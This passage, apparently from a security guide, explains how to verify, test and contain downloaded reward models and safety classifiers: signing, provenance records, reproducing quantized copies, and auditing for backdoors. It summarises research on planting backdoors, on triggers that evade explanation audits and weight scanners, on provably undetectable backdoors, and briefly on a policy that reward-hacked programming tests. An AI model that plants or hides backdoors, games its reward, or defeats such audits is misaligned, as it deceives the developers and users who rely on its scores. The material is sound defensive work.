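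The user's tool first checks the manifest's signature with the publisher's public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. It then recomputes the digest of each file on the user's disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. The model passes only if the signature is valid and every digest matches.

### One changed configuration file

Suppose a publisher signs a safety classifier made up of three files. After the release, someone edits the configuration to swap the labels "allowed" and "not allowed". The table compares the digests in the manifest with those of the user's copy. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters.

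| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the user's copy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | a41f | a41f | Yes |
| Configuration | 7c90 | 13ee | No |
| Chat template | d25b | d25b | Yes |

A single mismatch makes the whole signature check fail, even if the weights are intact and the edit changed only a few characters. In a Red Hat demonstration with an IBM language model, the check succeeded on the signed model, then failed after the configuration file was deleted.

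The attacker could try to hide the edit by writing 13ee into the manifest. The publisher's signature would then no longer match the manifest, and the attacker couldn't make a new publisher's signature without the publisher's private key. But the attacker could sign the new manifest with a different key and produce a mathematically valid signature. To catch this, the user has to specify whose signature the tool should accept.

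The check can't distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. If the manifest includes the model's documentation, even a corrected spelling mistake requires a new signature.

### Keys that last ten minutes

A publisher who signs with a long-lived private key has to protect it for years, because a thief could use it to sign hostile files. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces the long-lived key with one that the publisher uses only once. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends single-use keys as the default way to sign models.

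The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and the signing tool creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the login identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. The publisher signs the manifest and discards the private key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Someone who checks the model a year later uses the log entry or a trusted timestamp to confirm that the signature was made within those ten minutes.

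The user gives the checking tool the expected identity and the service that should have confirmed it. For IBM's Granite models up to version 4.2, these are an IBM email address and IBM's own login server.

If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, Sigstore's log makes the signature visible, but somebody at the company still has to look for it. Sigstore's developers overstate this protection when they write that the log prevents such a release.

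In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found a flaw that defeated the time limit on Sigstore's signing certificates. Sigstore accepted a defective kind of public key for which one fixed signature was valid for any file. Its handling of timestamps let an attacker who had once stolen a login token keep signing new files with an expired certificate. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The fixes covered Sigstore's Python library, which the model-signing tool uses, so the tool's users should update.

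### Which files the check covers

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a common signature format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any other listed files. OMS works with every model format, including safetensors, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary key pair.

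Signing each file separately would be less safe than signing them together. Red Hat points out that users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker might pair new weights with an old chat template, and both files would pass verification.

OMS protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studied the common practice of signing the weights or packaged programs while leaving templates and metadata open to change. An attack through the unsigned files could succeed despite valid signatures. Signing the whole bundle and checking all of it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

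A user who verifies only some of a model's files can miss tampering in the others. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) allows users to verify only the files they need, which saves time when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. But a loading library may also read a template or Python file that the user has overlooked. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* is stricter for its older models and requires users to check that no file has been added, removed or changed, except for version-control data.

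Even a complete check of the folder misses code that the library fetches from elsewhere. In the kernels flaw in Transformers, a configuration file could point to a second repository. A signature on the folder would have covered the configuration file but not the code in that repository. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a related problem with systems that combine models, prompt templates and adapters (small sets of additional weights) while running. Each part can have a valid signature even if nobody has approved the combination.

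CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading, since someone could alter the files in between. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a check when a publisher uploads a model to a hub and when a developer uses it to build another model.

### What a build record contains

A stored digest shows that files haven't changed since the user stored it, but not that they were the right files in the first place, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. A provenance attestation provides some evidence about whether they were the right files.

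The main framework for ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A SLSA record identifies the system that built a program and lists the build's instructions, parameters and environment variables, along with digests of the other software used in the build, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). It also identifies the source repository, the exact saved version of the code and the automated workflow, according to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026). A user can therefore reject a package built on a laptop instead of on the project's usual build service.

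C2PA is known mainly for labelling images and videos with their origin, but its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes records for a training run. These cover the datasets, the starting model and the machine, and the guidance proposes adding the training tools, the settings and the security of the environment. The table applies these ideas to a reward model.

| Input | What the record would contain | What a user still wouldn't know |
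|---|---|---|
| Data | Digests of the preference pairs, and how the developer divided and ordered them | Whether the annotators labelled the pairs honestly |
| Starting model | Its digest and a link to its own record | Whether it already had a backdoor |
| Code and settings | Digests of the training programs and libraries, and the chosen settings | Whether anyone had reviewed the code |
| Machine | Signed evidence of the hardware and software | Whether an intruder had found a way around that evidence |

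A provenance record that includes a dataset's digest could expose some of the attacks that researchers have tested. RankPoison, for example, reversed labels in a public dataset, so the altered copy's digest would no longer have matched the original's. But if a dishonest annotator had reversed the labels before anyone computed a digest, the poisoned data would have matched its record, and checking the digest would not have revealed the tampering.

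An attestation is also only as reliable as the system that issues it. If publishers write their own records, they can invent the contents. An automated build service makes this harder, but an intruder who controls the service can obtain a genuine signature for a false record. Nesbitt warns that a compromised workflow can publish a malicious release if the registry accepts the workflow's identity as permission to publish.

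Outsiders can check the provenance records of many software packages by rebuilding the software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian produce identical files when rebuilt. Training records are harder to check this way, because repeating a training run costs about as much as the original and tiny numerical differences between machines can lead to different weights. Users of most models therefore have to rely on whoever issued the record.

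### Signatures on converted copies

A signature on the original model doesn't cover a quantized copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest converter could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. Outsiders could in principle check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion, which takes much less compute than training the model.

A study of 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. The missing records are not evidence of tampering, since GGUF has no field for the details of the computer and software that made the file.

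Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and the exact recipe for some of the models, they reproduced seven of the eight files on one common type of processor and five on another. A different compiler setting from the usual one gave identical results on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The problem therefore looks solvable if converters adopt that setting and publish their recipes and calibration data.

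An approximate match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai found that small changes to as many as 0.2% of a model's weights could pass for ordinary differences between machines. In a reward model the size of InternLM2-7B-Reward, that would be about 15 million weights. Their statistical test missed one targeted change.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's scheme

CoSAI's members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Its paper, approved in September 2025, treats every signature as part of a claim made by a stated identity. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, and a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score.

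Users first decide which identities they trust and what they require of a model. They then verify the signature and check the signed information against those requirements. For example, a company might accept reward models only from two named publishers and refuse any in pickle format. If a publisher makes a false claim, users can stop trusting that publisher.

CoSAI describes three levels of adoption. At the first, a publisher signs the finished files. At the second, signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from. The third adds detailed records that a company's software can check automatically against its rules.

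The paper recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. If an insider alters the weights between those two points, the two signed digests will differ. A single signature at publication would cover the altered weights and would not reveal the change.

Signed claims about a model's properties need particular care, because they can be true even when the model has been tampered with. Puri and Prakash altered reward models to prefer harmful advice, and the altered models still did well on RewardBench 2. A dishonest publisher could truthfully sign such a score.

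CoSAI also claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is true only for users who check the signature and know, from a source other than the hub, whose signature to require.

### A proposed chain from data to output

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of records. It is an individual draft, not a standard, and was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and accepts such drafts from anyone. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October, and a revised version appeared in August.

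The draft links five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment on a particular system and each output. Each record contains the digest of the one before it. A training program that uses a reward model through an online service could use the chain to check that a score came from the expected weights.

The training-data record uses a Merkle tree. The developer computes a digest for each document, then a new digest for each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until only one remains. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset without revealing the rest. For a dataset the size of InternLM's, with 2.4 million preference pairs, such a proof would need at most 22 digests.

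These proofs show that a document was present but don't rule out poisoned documents, so an auditor looking for reversed labels would still need access to the data.

The draft's quantization record gives the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so that users can reject a copy whose errors are suspiciously large. Liu and Tsai's targeted change suggests that an attacker could keep the errors small enough to pass this check. They also note that the draft requires a digest of the conversion program but doesn't describe the program's environment well enough for others to recreate it.

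### Evidence from hardware

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer, can supply evidence that doesn't depend only on the publisher's word. The hardware measures the running program and uses its secret key to sign a statement that other people can verify. Such a statement could show that a certain conversion program produced a quantized copy from certain weights, without anyone having to repeat the conversion.

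C2PA's guidance allows a training record to include this kind of evidence, and Sharif's draft provides for it in the deployment record. The draft's example uses NVIDIA's H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard from the company OPAQUE that uses hardware evidence to restrict a model's weights to approved machines. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it can illustrate the checking procedure but doesn't test how well the protection works on actual hardware.

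Restricting where weights can run protects a publisher from theft more than it protects a user from a bad reward model. Even perfect hardware evidence would show only which program ran on which data. If the preference labels were poisoned, the evidence would show that the developer had trained on them, but not that they were poisoned.

### Three attackers

An impersonator like the one who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could sign the false model under a real account, because anyone with a suitable login can obtain a valid Sigstore signature. The check would succeed for a user who copied the expected identity from the false model card. Under CoSAI's scheme, the check would fail if the user had already decided to accept only OpenAI's identity. Sharif's longer chain wouldn't improve on this, because under the draft users fetch the keys from the provider's web address, and an impersonator can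 publish a complete set of valid records at their own address.

Signatures are most useful against an intruder who changes files at the hub. Both schemes detect the change because the intruder can't make the altered files match the publisher's signed manifest. But the intruder could delete the signature, and users who treat signing as optional might load the model anyway, so a missing signature has to count as a failure. The intruder might also substitute an older version that the publisher did sign, perhaps one with a known fault. To prevent this, the user has to specify the exact version as well as the signer.

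Whether a signature can stop a thief from impersonating a publisher also depends on where the publisher's identity comes from. A thief with only a stolen Hugging Face credential couldn't sign as IBM, because IBM's older Granite signatures depend on IBM's own login server. But if a hub automatically signed each upload with the account holder's identity, the thief's files could receive a valid signature.

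Neither scheme stops a publisher from signing a backdoored reward model. The digests match, the identity is correct and the provenance records may be accurate. Under Sharif's draft, the publisher could also sign a statement that it had screened the data for poisoning and found nothing. Once someone discovers the backdoor, the signatures make it hard for the publisher to deny having released the files, and linked records can help users find other models built from the same data or weights.

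### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These include its packaged versions of other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on NVIDIA's version of Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta approved them.

NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate for checking signatures from NGC itself. An intruder with enough control over NGC could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users who had saved the certificate earlier, or who compared it with a copy from another source, could detect the substitution.

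IBM began signing its Granite language models with version 4.0 in October 2025. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports IBM's claim that these were the first models with both a signature and a certificate for the AI management standard ISO 42001. NVIDIA had already been signing models for several months, so IBM could only have been the first to have both. IBM still calls signing an experimental feature.

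Starting with version 5.0, IBM replaced the Sigstore identity with a certificate under a root belonging to DigiCert, a company that issues certificates to many organisations. DigiCert's root alone doesn't identify IBM as the signer, so users need to compare the certificate's fingerprints with those listed on IBM's website. The models are hosted on Hugging Face, so an intruder would have to change both the models there and the fingerprints on IBM's site to mislead a user who checks them.

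Google's security team has also tested automatic signing on Kaggle, a hub that Google owns. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, checks the signature and displays the result. This requires almost no effort from publishers or users. However, Kaggle's systems both confirm the uploader's identity and request the signature, so an intruder who took them over might be able to sign models in other people's names.

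Users have been slower to automate their checks. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads one "remains manual". It identifies one exception, a Sigstore add-on in a Red Hat product, which adds a signature check to models that administrators have marked. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's own serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums (digests used to detect changes), but users have to check the signature themselves.

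Signed reward models and safety classifiers are harder to find. NVIDIA's catalogue includes *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, which grades answers on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. NVIDIA last updated it in November 2024, four months before the company began signing models in March 2025, and its entry has no "Signed" badge. NVIDIA may have signed it since, as the company now says it signs every model it publishes there. Any reward model or safety classifier added since signing began should have a signature.

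IBM says on its website that the Granite language models have signatures, but doesn't say whether its Granite Guardian safety classifiers do. InternLM2-7B-Reward had no signature file in April 2025. Anyone using an unsigned scorer can still record the digests of a copy they have reviewed and refuse any later download whose digests differ.

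## Testing a downloaded scorer and limiting the damage

A dishonest publisher can sign a bad scorer, so a user who has verified the files still needs to test whether its verdicts are sound. Tests can expose many faults but can't rule out a hidden one, so the user also needs to limit the harm a bad scorer could do.

### Checking the verdicts

The simplest test is to run the scorer on pairs of answers where the user already knows which is better, and count how often the better answer gets the higher score. A few hundred pairs will expose a reversed sign, swapped labels or a badly wrong chat template. They can also expose a planted preference if they cover the right subject. For example, 20 pairs of sound and harmful advice would probably have been enough to expose Puri and Prakash's altered reward models.

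The pairs should be private, because a publisher can train a scorer to do well on a public benchmark. The user should also record the raw scores, because comparisons within pairs miss a shift that affects every score equally. To look for favouritism, the user can change one detail in an answer, such as a company's name, and see whether the score moves.

Backdoors with rare triggers usually escape this kind of test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily measure accuracy on ordinary applications, but random checks will miss wrong decisions on rare ones.

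Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including it, and the user would need about 30,000 inputs to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, if the scorer gets 15% of ordinary cases wrong, the failure caused by the trigger would be one among about 4,500 errors.

### Comparing scorers

A second scorer lets the user check many more answers, because nobody has to label them first. The user runs both scorers on the same pairs of answers and looks at where they disagree. Even two good scorers will disagree on about 25% of pairs if each is right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated. On a subject where one scorer is always wrong because of a planted fault, they would disagree on 85%. Sorting the disagreements by subject can therefore reveal a fault that is hard to see in the overall rate.

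Comparing two scorers works only if they don't share the fault. Scorers fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same weights, and fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in those weights intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) built AI agents by fine-tuning backdoored base models on clean data, and the attack still worked. Two scorers with a common origin could both give the attacker's verdict, and their agreement would wrongly reassure the user.

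Shared training data can cause the same problem. Puri and Prakash used two Skywork reward models with different base models, but Skywork trained both on the same 26 million preference pairs. Comparing them might expose a fault in one base model but probably not reversed labels in the data. A better comparison would use a model from a different publisher, with a different base model and dataset, although complete independence is hard to find because developers often reuse public datasets.

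The second scorer is also useful during training. If the main scorer's average reward keeps rising while the second scorer's falls, the policy has probably learned something that only the main scorer rewards. The cause could be an ordinary flaw in the main scorer that the policy found by trial and error, rather than tampering, so the user still has to read the answers to learn what is happening.

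### Reading samples during training

People can notice faults that no test set anticipated. Reading a few samples during the run would have exposed OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019. A reviewer who reads 100 random answers from each saved version of the policy has a 95% chance of coming across a habit that appears in 3% of that version's answers. Recognising it as a habit is harder, because one mention of a goblin looks like a joke. Reviewers should therefore compare the samples with answers from before training.

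Reading the highest-scoring answers is more efficient than reading only random ones, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. A user can do this before training by having the starting model write many answers to each prompt and reading those the scorer ranks first. But reviewers won't see a backdoor if no prompt or answer in the sample contains the trigger.

### Auditing a classifier through its explanations

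A black-box audit uses only a model's answers, without access to its weights. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, August 2026) tests such an audit on language models that give each text a label and a short explanation. When a trigger determines the label, the text itself may offer no good reason for it, so the explanation often has little to do with the text. The audit measures this mismatch as

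drift = 1 − the larger of (word overlap, clause similarity).

Word overlap is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that also appear in the text, and clause similarity measures how closely the explanation matches any one clause. The user runs the audit on 256 clean examples and, for each label, sets a limit that about 5% of them exceed. The system sends any new input above the limit to a person.

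Liu and Zou planted four common kinds of backdoor in each of two chat models. Before the audit, at least 98.7% of inputs with a trigger received the attacker's label. The table shows the share of inputs with a trigger that still received that label without being flagged, as a range across the four kinds of backdoor.

| Task | Missed attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | Missed attacks, Mistral 7B | Clean inputs flagged, both models |
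|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% | 2.2–3.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0–0.6% | 0% | 1.7–3.2% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 0% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.5–3.7% |
| News topics (AG News) | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% | 2.2–3.7% |

Classifying toxic comments is the task closest to safety classification, and the audit missed less than 2% of attacks there. The clear exception was a trigger designed to blend into news articles, where the audit missed half of the attacks on Qwen but only 1% on Mistral. The audit's success therefore depends partly on the explanations a particular model generates.

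Liu and Zou then made the test harder by training Qwen to write convincing explanations for its false labels. On the news task, the audit missed 69–92% of these attacks, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs. Another version, which needs more computation, has the model quote its evidence, then checks whether it gives the same label when it sees only the quotation. This version still missed 46–63%, which Liu and Zou consider too many for automatic blocking. It also relies on the suspect model to check itself.

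False alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. Suppose a developer audits a million comments, 100 of which contain a trigger. At the detection and false-alarm rates for toxic comments, the audit might catch 98 of the 100 but also wrongly flag up to 37,000 harmless comments. At that upper limit, about one in every 380 flagged comments would contain a trigger.

Users could apply the audit to an AI judge that explains its verdicts, although Liu and Zou did not test one. They can't use it on a reward model that returns only a number. The audit also examines one input at a time, so it can't show before training whether a downloaded model has a backdoor.

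### Searching weights and internal activity

Inspecting the model itself might reveal a backdoor even if the user never finds the trigger. The strongest recent results are for language models that write text, and none of the studies described here tested a reward model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise training data. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of that data and collects phrases that recur. It then adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's answers and internal activity change in ways typical of a trigger.

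The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and five of six with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies. The scanner wouldn't work unchanged on a typical reward model, which has no output layer for writing text and so can't reproduce its training data.

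Comparing internal activity may be easier to adapt. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The two models then differ most on prompts that set off the backdoor or resemble those that do.

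In all eight backdoored models tested, the difference on triggered prompts was at least seven standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. Prompts related to the trigger often stood out too. When the trigger was obsessive praise of Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter also scored unusually high, which would give an investigator a lead. This helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topics.

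The method needs no written answers, so it might work on a reward model if the user has a clean model to start from. Testing each suspect model takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. The method produces a ranked list of prompts for a person to interpret, and does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. The "reward hacking" model in the study was a policy that had learned to cheat on programming tests, not a reward model.

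Anthropic's earlier *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that a simple detector could use a model's internal activity to separate prompts that would set off a backdoor from other prompts. The detector was built from one pair of contrasting example dialogues and scored above 99%, where 50% means guessing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports almost perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but its researchers already knew the triggers and wanted to learn how they worked.

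Other methods compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to list the words that a change in weights affects most. A language model then compared this list with a description of what the fine-tuning should have changed. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, but missed all 48 backdoors in adapters and all 12 that changed only one character of a web address.

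Running the models worked at least as well. When the language model instead saw how the base and fine-tuned models differed on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Most of these tests used a very small model with 270 million weights. A reward model would also need a different kind of summary, because it outputs a score instead of choosing words.

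A method for finding backdoors can work very well on ordinary ones and fail when an attacker plans for it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models, but from none of the 16 whose attacker knew which weights the method examined. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the best method ranked a word connected to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but every method tested failed on some backdoor or evasion attempt.

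Haselhorst and colleagues had more encouraging results against a prepared attacker. Training a model to evade their method cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

Detectors also need testing outside the conditions their developers chose. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring fine-tuned models through their weights, partly because the variety of real prompts makes internal activity hard to interpret. When Boisvert and colleagues tried this method on their backdoored agents, it failed to detect the malicious behaviour, as did four guardrail models, which screen inputs or actions for harm.

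### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible input.

They constructed two main kinds of backdoor, each with a different guarantee.

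| | Backdoor based on digital signatures | Backdoor hidden in random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are infeasible to solve |
| What the tester can examine | The classifier's answers to any inputs | All the weights and the training data |
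| Remaining weakness | Someone inspecting the network might notice the part that checks signatures | One triggered input, seen beside its original, reveals the secret key |

In the signature construction, the attacker adds a small component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature. If it is, the component replaces the classifier's output with the attacker's answer. Only the attacker has the key for making valid signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is true even if they can read all the weights, which may reveal that the network contains a signature checker.

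The other construction hides the alteration itself. The network computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, the training program chooses the weights wᵢ, and the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. A small change to the input that matches the pattern reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

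Further training may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same answers but ordinary training steps no longer change it. One defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the classifier's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate. It is also hard to apply to text, where there is no obvious way to change a word slightly.

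Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is too broad a claim about downloaded scorers. Their proof against a tester who can read the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer, whereas modern reward models have dozens of layers, and training can change all of them. Their signature result covers any classifier but leaves open whether someone reading the weights could spot the added component. Both results also concern backdoors built specially to stay hidden. Attackers who use ordinary fine-tuning may leave traces, as the successful scans show.

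*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning labels, the usual way of planting a backdoor, can't achieve this kind of secrecy. The attacker relies on training to learn which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn this way, because training wouldn't plant it either.

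Experiments on four language models fit the proof. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

Kaneko extends the argument to poisoned preference data that passes through a reward model into a policy, but the experiments did not include a reward model. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a scorer is unlikely to have. A dishonest publisher doesn't have to rely on poisoned labels. Kaneko cites a 2024 study in which researchers built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models.

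### Keeping the scorer in a separate process

Since testing can miss a backdoor, the user should assume that a downloaded scorer might be malicious and give it as little access as possible. The training program only needs to send the scorer text and receive a number for each answer, so the scorer can run in its own container or virtual machine, with read-only access to its model files and no passwords, internet connection or access to the policy's weights.

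The container has to hold everything that comes with the model. If the training program loads the tokenizer itself, any custom tokenizer code runs outside the container. The scorer's reply also has to be plain text or a fixed numerical format, not a pickle file, which could run code on the training server. The training program should check that it received the right number of scores and that all are finite.

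Connections to other internal systems need the same care as connections to the internet. The agents in the Hugging Face breach got out through a package server. A scorer doesn't need access to a package server once its software is installed, so the user can remove that access before loading the model.

These measures stop hostile code from stealing passwords or editing the policy directly, unless it exploits a flaw in the isolation. They don't prevent false scores, whether from a backdoor in the weights or from hostile code inside the container.

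Limiting scores to a fixed range helps only a little. A one-point error fits within almost any useful range and can still change the policy greatly if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

### Saved checkpoints and retraining

If the user discovers a fault during training, saved copies of the policy let them return to an earlier version. A copy of a model the size of InternLM2-7B-Reward takes up 14.7 GB. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the user typically also needs a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, this takes about 88 GB, so 20 full checkpoints would need almost 1.8 TB. Storage is cheap compared with repeating a long run, but the user still has to pay again for all the training after the chosen checkpoint.

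Choosing which checkpoint to restore can be difficult, because a fault may affect the policy long before anyone notices. The user can run the same prompts through each saved version to find where the unwanted behaviour begins to increase. Earlier versions that look normal may already have begun to change, so the safest choice is the copy from just before reinforcement learning with the bad scorer.

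The user then needs a replacement scorer, and can train one from a trusted base model if the publisher has released the training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For a model with 7.36 billion weights and 2.4 million preference pairs, with an average of 500 tokens for each answer and its prompt, that is about 10²⁰ operations. One H100 processor running at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about three days. Training on Skywork's 26 million pairs would take about 33 days, or a little over four days on eight processors.

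Those figures exclude failed attempts, tests and the work of checking the data, which may cost more than the computing. The new scorer may also be less accurate than the original if the publisher left out details of the training method. Retraining removes any alterations to the original scorer's weights but not poisoned labels in the published data, so the user should check a sample of the pairs by hand before training.
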